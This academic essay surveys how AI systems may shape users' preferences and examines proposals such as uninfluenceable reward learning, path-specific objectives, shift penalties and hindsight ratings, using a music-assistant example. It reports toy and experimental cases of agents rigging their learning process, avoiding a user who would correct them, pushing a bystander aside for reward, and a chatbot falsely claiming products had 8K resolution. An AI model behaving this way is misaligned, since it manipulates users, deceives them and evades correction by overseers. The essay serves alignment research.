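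Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits distance from the baseline. All three routes pass if δ_max is 3, including the two that cover the whole distance in a week. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap could grow from one week to the next. The formula also compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to push a listener's taste up or down by one star would pass, because the expected change would be zero. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the full range of probabilities in their definition of influence.

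The size of the gap depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. If a tutor would have explained the quartet just as well, the assistant's explanation creates no gap. They also acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction or other serious harm. Choosing the baseline therefore requires the judgement about legitimacy that the limits seemed to avoid.

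A change doesn't gain authority by being small or slow, but such limits are still useful as a precaution when nobody can tell education from manipulation. They reduce the damage from mistakes, and a true speed limit would give people time to notice a change and object.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, sets a different kind of boundary, under which a system may adapt its tone and level of detail to its user but not its factual accuracy. Gârbacea warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences, but the boundary doesn't limit how far or how fast this may happen.

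### Disclosure and endorsement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The document defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Since the definition includes the word "illegitimate", we can't use it alone to work out which means are legitimate. But the document gives examples of acceptable means, such as evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

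Explaining the quartet is clearly acceptable by these standards, and exploiting the listener's vanity is not. The playlist is harder to classify because the definition is stated in terms of beliefs and actions, while the playlist mainly changes what she enjoys.

Askell and colleagues also offer a disclosure test. They treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is trying to influence her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. The explanation passes because the listener can already see what the assistant is doing. The flattery fails if she would be upset to learn that the assistant was exploiting her wish to seem clever. The result for the playlist depends on what she asked for. If she was trying to acquire a taste for the music, she would be glad to hear "I'm playing this twice a week so that you'll come to like it", but she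 would be irritated if she had only wanted background music.

The test resembles Christman's, but it is easier to use because the assistant can apply it before acting. It can wrongly reject a good argument because the person is upset to learn that it came from a machine, or wrongly accept serious manipulation because the person is too easygoing to mind. The result also depends on how the disclosure is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Similarly, an assistant could describe the same playlist as "broadening your taste" or as "wearing down your resistance".

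Under another test in the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. Askell and colleagues don't apply this test to approval in general. If we extend it to the listener, the explanation should pass, and the playlist passes if she is glad of her new taste when she knows how she got it. The flattery should fail if she considers the assistant's method when she reflects and still minds having been flattered.

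The timing of the listener's reflection matters. Kanwal and Tran also require reflective endorsement, but they judge it from the person's final state of mind. A listener whom the assistant has thoroughly won over may then endorse all three routes, and Beth would endorse her brainwashing. Asking the listener beforehand avoids this, but it lets her earlier self veto tastes that she can't yet understand.

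Both disclosure and endorsement become less reliable if developers train on them. Suppose an assistant discloses its methods and earns reward whenever the listener doesn't object. It could earn that reward by choosing methods she has no reason to resent, or by gradually turning her into someone who doesn't mind being flattered.

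## The view that a learner should disregard approval it could have influenced

Deciding which influences are legitimate is hard, and a system rewarded for people's endorsement may learn to produce it. Some researchers try to avoid the decision by giving the learner a target that its own actions can't change. If nothing the music assistant does to the listener can change the standard used to score it in training, making her easier to please won't raise its score, and nobody has to decide whether the playlist educated or manipulated her.

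This view is a rule for designing learners, and it implies nothing about whether the approval is fitting. Its defenders can agree that a listener who has learned to follow the cello approves of the quartet fittingly. They would still have the learner ignore her new rating, much as some courts exclude an improperly obtained confession, even a true one, so that the police have no reason to obtain others that way. The rule loses evidence, because the learner also ignores ratings from people it has helped to hear the music's merit.

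### A child who chooses whom to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that act on their values while still learning them. Their main example is a child who is unsure whether to value being a banker or a doctor, and who decides by asking one parent. Either parent will give a definite answer, which the child will adopt. Banking is the easier value to satisfy, so a child who adopts it will score 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

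Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Asking then teaches the child nothing. The child chooses its values by choosing which parent to ask, and it gets the higher score by asking the mother.

It will ask her even at a cost. The table shows what happens if asking the mother loses one point under either value.

| Whom the child asks | Score if banking is the right value | Score if medicine is the right value | Score by the value the child adopts |
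|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better whichever value is right. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares 9 with 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. More exactly, a process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions it might select, weighted by their probabilities, is the same for every policy. They prove that for any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy does worse than some other policy according to every one of them, as the child does when it accepts a loss to ask its mother.

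An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and everything the learner observes is evidence about those facts. The probability of a reward function R after a history h is then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that the learner might be in. The learner's actions can affect how much it finds out, but they can't affect P(R | μ). If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they will say, its question is of this kind, and it can't gain by asking one parent instead of the other.

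A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that makes it want the other side to win. The chance that it will want White to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by taking the action, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Limits on the average change in people's tastes have the same weakness.

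### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using the example of a goal in an envelope. A new system told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal, but one told to pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own. Designers can prevent this by telling the system to pursue what the envelope would have contained an hour from now if they had never switched the system on. The system can still write something in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

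For the listener, the target becomes the rating she would have given in April if the assistant had been off since January. The assistant's explanation, playlist and flattery don't affect that rating. Unlike a rule that ties value to her tastes in January, this one lets the target change. If a friend would have taught her to love the quartet by April anyway, the assistant should try to satisfy that taste.

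Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a small grid. Money, which is worth 10 to an agent that values banking, lies just north of the starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to an agent that values medicine, lies just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move costs 0.1, and an agent that has asked neither parent gives the two values equal weight. The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, whose target was the value the mother would name.

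When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to avoid asking. Without an answer, it valued the money at half of 10, so going straight to the money scored 4.9 by its own measure. An answer would have reduced that score to less than 1. But medicine was the right value, and by that standard the agent scored −0.1. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. A company might have a similar reason not to survey its users if its recommender does well while their real wishes remain unclear.

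When the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent went to ask the mother and came back before taking the money, even though her answer was always the same. It scored 9.5, while the counterfactual agent skipped the question and scored 9.9. When each parent's answer was an independent coin toss, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 points but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0.

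The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct by choosing a default policy of walking to her. A default of walking to the father would have made him the authority. Under the remedy, the designers make this choice instead of the learner, and they have to make it well.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it under the default policy. For example, the listener might discover, thanks to the assistant, that music after ten o'clock keeps her awake, and ask it to stop. The assistant might keep playing, because she would not have found this out or made the request if it had been off.

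A system that cannot influence its learning target may still learn about it in bad ways. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may have reason to seek more information about what people want, and in an extreme case might interrogate someone by force. They suggest letting users change the learning process itself, and having the system plan as if no such change will happen, so that it has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about.

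### Scoring an action as if opinions had been left alone

Another proposal keeps the learning process the same but changes how the system scores its actions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and a system that tried to change it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, and even ranking them may be unethical.

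The designers list the delicate parts, Z, and choose a default action, ā. The system then scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

the total reward if Z had developed as it would have under the default, while everything else responded to a. Ordinary training would use U(a, Z_a), in which the delicate parts respond as well. The change removes the instrumental control incentive over opinions, because no path in the causal diagram now runs from the action through them to the reward.

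In an invented example, the assistant can play either the quartet or a familiar song each evening for 100 evenings. The listener always rates the song at four stars. She would give the quartet two stars on each of the first ten evenings and five on each evening after that. Ordinary scoring gives the quartet 20 + 450 = 470 stars and the song 400, so the assistant plays the quartet and changes her taste. If the scoring holds her taste at its default, the quartet gets only 200 stars, so the assistant plays the song, even if the quartet is a masterpiece.

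Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

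The same flexibility affects induced approval. If the assistant accidentally leads the listener to love the quartet, a path-specific assistant that starts each evening from her present taste will play it for her. It acts on approval that it helped to produce, but it never chooses an action in order to produce such approval. The envelope rule is stricter, since it would disregard her new taste for as long as she would not have acquired it without the assistant. Starting from her present taste also allows accidental changes to accumulate, because each one becomes part of the next evening's starting point.

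The method needs an estimate of how opinions would have developed. Designers can get one by simulating a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how opinions usually drift, or assuming that opinions stay as they are. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy. Readers' loyalty changed as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, because they had not classed loyalty as delicate. Leaving it out was also a moral choice, since a log of visits may not show whether a reader is loyal or dependent.

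No experiment can measure the required effects over several steps without further assumptions. The assistant would have to estimate how the listener would respond to a month of quartets if she still had the taste of someone who had never heard them, and nobody can observe her in that condition. A simulation can produce an estimate, but it will only be as accurate as the simulation's model of the listener.

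The safety of the method depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, the assumption that effects the system has no incentive to produce are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, because most people can think critically and others push them in many directions. The assumption is hard to prove, though a single counterexample would refute it. For example, if the videos that most interest a viewer, given her present views, would also radicalise her, a recommender that picks videos only for interest will radicalise her even though it has no incentive to.

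### Initial values, natural change and no influence at all

Carroll and colleagues compare three objectives meant to remove the reward for changing someone. The notation follows their dynamic-reward model, where θ is a person's state of mind.

- Initial values score every step by the values the person has at the start: R_θ0.
- Natural shifts score each step t by the values she would probably have had at t under the inaction policy: Σ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ, summed over the possible states of mind θ.
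- The constrained objective uses her actual values at each step, R_θt, but allows only policies that leave the probabilities of her states of mind exactly as they would be under inaction.

If Bob starts with his original values, the system leaves him alone under all three objectives. It also leaves Diana on her sofa, because her numbers are the same. The objectives give different results if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. He recovers after any step in which the system does nothing. The table gives the scores over three steps, using the earlier numbers.

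| What the system does | Initial values | Natural shifts | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows conspiracies throughout | 300 | −100 | Not allowed |
| Shows one, then does nothing | −100 | 120 | Not allowed |
| Does nothing throughout | −300 | −80 | −80 |

If the system optimizes for Bob's initial values, it keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and would convert him again if he recovered by chance. This is lock-in, where the values a person had at one time become hard to change later. Carroll and colleagues note that periodic retraining may not help, since the converted Bob will ask the system to continue whenever anyone consults him.

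A fixed target can even give an agent a reason to resist change. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that judges the future by its current reward function but expects its later actions to follow whatever function it has by then. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent avoids the user, who would have corrected it, and keeps gathering rocks. If later ratings were going to redirect an assistant of this kind, it would have a reason to keep the listener's tastes as they were in January.

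The natural-shift objective does better for Bob, but the system still influences him. It shows him one conspiracy theory, because he would have valued it at that moment anyway, and then stops. Seeing it keeps him a conspiracy theorist for one more step, when he scores being left alone at −100. The system scores that step at 10, using the values he would have had by then without its influence.

Only the constrained objective leaves his development untouched, because the best policy under it is to do nothing. Inaction was the only optimal policy under this objective in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examined. An assistant that must never affect what people think or want may be able to give them little help.

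### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

A softer approach allows influence but penalizes it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences moved towards what they expected the system to offer. Some preferences made users more predictable and therefore more profitable, so a recommender that planned ahead gained by pushing users towards those preferences.

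The researchers scored the penalised recommender on each item by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They weighted the three scores equally and treated the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender. The table shows the results for recommenders that planned ahead.

| How the researchers scored the items users chose | Without penalty | With penalty |
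|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users ended up choosing things that they would, on average, have slightly disliked earlier. The penalty more than doubled the sum, though this is partly to be expected, because the penalised recommender was trained on that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

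Real companies can't see their users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained entirely against this network still scored 15.52 by the true preferences, compared with 3.36 for one trained without the penalty. When the researchers used the network's estimates for evaluation, the original unpenalised recommender scored too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but the penalised one still ranked above it, as it did by the true preferences. A developer might therefore detect a harmful shift before release. This would require real people to resemble the simulated ones, and the researchers had deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation.

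Random recommendations also changed the simulated users' preferences, but in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommender. The researchers would ideally have compared against users who could consider all the available content and choose freely among it, but nobody has data on such people, so the change they call natural is the effect of a different feed.

### The poet

The case of Derek, the would-be poet, shows that a system can avoid influencing the values it aims to satisfy and still change the person. An assistant that serves Derek's initial values will push him into poetry. It will keep encouraging him after he has come to hate the life and each step of it scores −10 by his new values. Only living as a poet could satisfy his original ambition, but that life would also make him lose the ambition. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct cases in which an assistant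 that serves initial values makes the person arbitrarily miserable later.

Switching to natural shifts doesn't help. If the assistant had done nothing, Derek would never have tried poetry and so would have kept his ambition, and the system scores his life by the values he would have had in that case. The envelope instruction leads to the same result. A path-specific assistant might also start him on his career, though one that began each day from his present attitude would let him stop once he hated it. The constrained objective avoids the problem by forbidding the encouragement, but it would also forbid encouraging someone who would have loved being a poet.

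### Teaching, therapy and the missing baseline

People sometimes use a system because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in their influence. They imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his initial preferences and keeps serving them. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them on his own.

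A defender could reply that Charlie's initial values include a wish to get better, and that an assistant serving those values should help him change. This is a good reply, but the formal model can't express it directly because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, their reward functions score what happens in the world and can't score a move from one reward function to another. Adding such scores would let the model represent a listener's wish to acquire a taste for quartets, but it would also bring back the problem of telling whether a system had induced the wish.

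Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions often shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Few people would want a tutor or a doctor to disregard the approval this work produces.

There may also be no baseline to use. An uninfluenceable process requires that there already be a fact about what the person values before anyone asks. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. Answers vary with whether people choose, rate or price the options, and people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A listener who has never heard a string quartet may have no settled attitude to the music, and a questionnaire meant to record her initial values could create some of them.

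The counterfactual world also becomes harder to describe as more people use assistants. If the listener's friends all use them, designers must decide whether "had the system been off" means that only her assistant was off or that every assistant was. If only hers was off, her baseline still includes the tastes her friends acquired from their assistants. If every assistant was off, the baseline describes a society that nobody has observed.

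Carroll and colleagues advise designers to be more cautious about influence when inaction is especially hard to define. This is sensible, but it means designers have to be most cautious in the cases where the rule gives them the least guidance.

### A mathematical model of lock-in

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind ask what would happen to a population whose assistants hold people to their past values. They answer with equations and computer simulations, without observing real users.

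Their model represents values as points in space. V is what a person values, M is her assistant's estimate of V, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in present social conditions. For one person and one assistant,

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here w is how fast she learns from experience, λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards that estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but admit that the term is unusual and that one could see it as a kind of influence. They assume that this pull exists, and since the estimate M follows her values V with a delay, it pulls her towards what she used to value.

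If E moves at a constant speed v, V and M eventually follow at the same speed. M must then trail V by v/λ, so the assistant drags her back at a rate of αv/λ. Her own learning has to overcome this drag as well as keep pace with E, which it can do only if she is far enough behind. Her lag is

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With the model's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w = 0.05, v = 0.002), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the assistant exerts no pull. Raising α to 0.4 increases the lag to 0.2. With α back at 0.1, faster updating (λ = 0.5) reduces the lag from 0.08 to 0.048.

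An assistant that serves fixed initial values never updates, so its λ is zero. The same equations then imply that her values move at only w/(α + w) of the speed of E. This fraction is one third with the default settings, and she falls further behind as long as conditions keep changing.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, total error rises with α, so any fixed amount of pull adds to it. This result follows largely from their assumptions. In their model, the assistant cannot help a person notice that conditions have changed, and when she delegates a task, it acts on M, which is even further out of date than V.

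The simulations extend the result to 1,000 pairs of people and assistants who also influence one another. After a sudden change in E, populations with a stronger pull took longer to recover. In one extreme case, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stayed far from E. Recovery was slowest when the pull was strong and updating was slow.

The stuck population also kept using its assistants. In the model, people stop using an assistant when M differs from V, regardless of the distance from E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Something similar could happen to a listener who is delighted with an assistant that matches her tastes perfectly because it has helped keep those tastes from changing.

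In an extension, social conditions themselves follow what people value, at a rate κ. The speed at which society changes is then

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where v is now the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the default settings and an illustrative κ of 0.05, society moves at half that speed if assistants exert no pull and at a third of it if they do. So the assistants delay the change as well as people's adjustment to it.

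The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull and speed up the assistant's learning whenever a person's values are far from E. If the pull is weakened without faster learning, M stays near the old values and draws her back to them once the pull returns. But the remedy requires measuring how far her values are from E, and so requires a view about which values suit the times. Tomašev and colleagues say that real systems would have to rely on proxy signals for this. A designer who adopts the remedy still has to make much the same kind of judgement that an uninfluenceable target was supposed to make unnecessary.

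Their measure of success also counts every change in E as an improvement. They acknowledge that a society might instead drift towards eroding human rights, and that attachment to older values could then protect people. In such a society, an assistant that loosened its hold whenever someone fell behind would do so when that person most needed that hold.

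## The view that approval must hold up across a person's earlier, later and better-informed selves

Many of the learning rules discussed so far take as final the judgment of one version of the listener, such as the one who disliked the quartet in January or the one who loves it in April. On a fifth view, no single version's judgment should be final, so a learner should give her five stars in April some weight but check them against what her other selves would think.

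An AI system could check whether approval holds up across a person's different selves by weighing their judgments against one another, giving each self a veto, or estimating what the person would approve of if she knew more.

### Weighing the selves

The philosopher Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company. Its members are the selves who exist at different times, and whichever one exists now is the chief executive, who has to decide on behalf of them all. The value of an option is then a weighted average,

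V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_nU_n,

where U₁ is how highly the first self rates the life that the option leads to, w₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to one. Only values are averaged in this way. For beliefs about what will happen, the person relies on the ones she has now.

Suppose the assistant can turn the listener into a devotee of difficult chamber music. The numbers here are invented. If the assistant leaves her alone, she will rate her musical life at 6, both now and later. If it changes her, her later self will rate that life at 9, but her present self rates it at 3 because she would rather keep her songs. If the later self's rating has weight w and the present self's has weight 1 − w, changing her is worth 3(1 − w) + 9w, or 3 + 6w, which exceeds 6 only if w is more than one half. The last column of the table shows a second kind of influence, which would make her a fanatic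 who rates the same life at 33.

| Weight of the later self | Leave her alone | Make her a devotee | Make her a fanatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 7.5 | 25.5 |

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between two careers. She rates a life in conservation at 6 and a life in the police at 2, but police work would change her values until she rated it at 18. She should join the police only if her future self's values get more than a quarter of the weight.

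Pettigrew leaves people some freedom in setting the weights. A self may deserve more weight if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices, shares many of its memories and beliefs, or has similar values. A self with morally abhorrent values may get no weight.

Fanaticism is a problem for this approach because if the later self has any fixed weight above zero, an influencer can win by making that self enthusiastic enough. Pettigrew's example of Fernando suggests a reply. Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, but he knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. It seems wrong that his retired self should get its way merely by wanting the money badly enough. Pettigrew answers that the more extreme the retired Fernando's values become, the less they resemble his present values, and so the less weight they get.

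The reply works only if the weight falls fast enough. In the listener's case, it must at least halve whenever the gap between her two ratings of the changed life doubles. The learner could also keep every gap small by changing her slightly each month, so that each new self would closely resemble the one before and receive a large weight.

Weighing has another feature that a learner could exploit. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet either way, but Pettigrew recommends the first menu because you will at least be eating something you love. This advice is sensible for dessert, but applied to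 a music service, the same reasoning favours turning listeners into people who love whatever the service can supply.

All of this assumes that a score of 9 from one self means as much as a 9 from another. Pettigrew compares combining scores that lack a common scale to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that needs neither weights nor a common scale. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

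EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that policy π is expected to earn when judged by the values θ, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and Θ contains every set of values that the person could come to have under some policy. The system may influence her only if its policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values in Θ.

Several policies may pass, and inaction always does. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition, Pareto efficiency, and call the combined rule ParetoUD. The system must choose a passing policy for which no other passing policy does better by one set of values without doing worse by another. The next table applies the rule to the listener, again with invented scores.

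| What the assistant does | By her present values | By her values after explanations | By her values after the playlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Explains one quartet | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Explains a series of quartets | 11 | 25 | 13 |
| Uses the playlist | 6 | 15 | 25 |

The playlist fails because her present self would rather the assistant did nothing. Both kinds of explanation pass. Doing nothing also passes, but it is not efficient because either explanation does better in every column. The rule doesn't determine which of the two explanations the assistant should give.

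Raising the playlist's score from 25 to 2,500 would make no difference, because the rule compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores, so a fanatical self has no more power than any other.

The rule also protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, because his original self vetoes them. It protects him even if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, because he can still return to his original values, so they count.

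But the tired Diana can veto her trainer's nudge in the same way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that when a person's possible selves disagree enough, inaction may be the only policy that passes. They suggest designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

The rule may be even stricter than it first appears, because it gives a veto to selves that the system could produce but never would. For example, if the assistant could make the listener hate musical explanations by bullying her for months, that hypothetical self could block an explanation she would welcome today. The better a system is at changing people, the more such selves there are, so the rule restricts the most persuasive systems most. That is more reassuring if the system spreads propaganda than if it teaches well.

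A self also has a veto only while the system can still bring the person into that state. If the assistant permanently changed the listener last year, and its designers work out the reachable states from today, they will leave out her earlier values. To include those values, the designers would have to start from a date before the system had influenced her.

### Asking someone who knows more

A person's actual selves might all be wrong. The listener could love an empty exercise in January, in April and for the rest of her life because she never hears anything better. Agreement among her selves is some evidence that her approval is fitting, but weaker evidence if they share the same ignorance.

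The philosopher Peter Railton's account of a person's good offers a way around this. Roughly, something is good for her if a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want it. This ideal advisor knows more than the person she advises, so the two may want different things for themselves. A version of the listener who knew every quartet might find this one dull, yet recommend it as a good place to begin. The advisor would also be hard to fool with flattery, because she would know exactly how it had worked.

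In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", a powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those wishes agreed.

Carroll and colleagues group the appeal to an ideal self with objectives that score everything by a single privileged set of values. They don't object to these if the designers pick the right values, but picking them takes a moral judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics. An AI that serves those values can also cause the person to reject them, as happened to Derek the poet. And the ideal self may be one that no policy could bring about, in which case it has no veto under the unanimity rule.

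It is also unclear what making a person ideally rational would change about them. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension. The government could nudge the worker to pay £200 by presenting the choice differently, without removing any option. Whether an ideally rational version of the worker would be glad of this depends on whether making someone rational removes a strong tendency to care less about the distant future. Experts disagree about when that tendency is irrational. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always go by the worker's own view of rationality.

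A more basic objection starts from the claim in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that people construct their preferences when they face a choice. If they do, giving the listener more information may create a verdict on the quartet rather than reveal an existing one.

### Ratings that come after the consequences

Developers can't consult an ideal advisor, but they can tell a rater more before she rates. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and courses.

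In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. There are three on offer, and only the chatbot can see their features. If she rates the chatbot as soon as they finish talking, it can get a higher rating by making her optimistic about what she is going to buy. Under RLHS, a language model simulates what happens next before she gives her rating. She might buy a television, for example, and find out whether it has 8K resolution. The chatbot's claims about a television may affect whether she buys it, but they don't affect whether the simulated television has 8K resolution.

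For training, another language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. Liang and colleagues generated 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They then tested the shopping chatbot on 200 people, randomly assigning each person to a version trained on immediate ratings or one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants had a set requirement and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

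The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1, and overpaying for a suitable product scored less.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
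| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the first row would have judged the two chatbots equally good. In one example from the study, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

This is good evidence that developers should collect ratings later when approval depends on a prediction. It is weaker evidence about changes in taste, because the researchers gave participants their requirements and the outcome determined whether a product met them. The theoretical argument for RLHS also assumes that the person's underlying preferences stay fixed. If a chatbot could change what its customers wanted, rating it afterwards would amount to using final reward, which encourages the chatbot to make such changes.

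Under MONA, by contrast, the overseer does not see outcomes. A developer who shows raters the outcomes protects them from false promises, but may again reward the system for plans that work by changing the raters.

### Influence that certifies itself

Any test that consults the changed person has the same weakness. She may sincerely endorse the change because of the change.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether this means their judgement before the nudge or after it. The timing often doesn't matter. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so he approves of his doctor's text messages both before and after receiving them. But Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings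 put him off. Afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it, so he approves of the warnings' effect on him only once they have changed his mind.

Mary's case is harder. Her health insurer enrols her by default in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it and stays. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that and stayed. She had no preference beforehand and would endorse either default afterwards, so the insurer can't use her judgement to choose between them. Sunstein admits that it may not be comforting to count a nudge as a success because it altered what people prefer, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother. Fabian and Dold note in *Agentic preferences* (2022) that several critics regard preferences that depend on the nudge as a serious obstacle to nudging.

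The economist Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, complains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their standard, and that their case would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. A company with an AI product would be similarly tempted to cite what users wanted beforehand when that favoured the product, and how satisfied they were afterwards when it didn't.

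Pettigrew shows that requiring approval both before and after a nudge isn't enough. Suppose someone without children values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. As a parent, the same person would value these lives at only 12 and 8. The person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it meets the requirement. Yet the nudge replaces a life the person would have gone on valuing at 120 with one they value at only 12.

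Pettigrew's own test requires approval both before and after the nudge, with approval based on the weighted averages. If the present self has a weight of three quarters, parenthood is worth 99 and remaining childless is worth 120, so the nudge correctly fails the test.

The weighted test gives a more troubling result in another case. This person values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting a child. With the same weights, parenthood is worth 38, so the test allows the government to nudge the person to adopt even though they don't currently want to. Pettigrew accepts this result, though only if the government has good evidence of the weights that the person would use. But the result depends on the 128, which comes from a self that exists only if the nudge succeeds. If that value were 24 or less, the test would not allow the nudge.

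Many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong to nudge them towards ends they wouldn't have chosen if they had considered the matter. Someone nudged into becoming a parent may still be perfectly autonomous, since they endorse their new life on reflection. Pettigrew objects because governments, and perhaps other very powerful actors, shouldn't shape people's ends. A company whose AI assistant talks to millions of people every day might be such an actor.

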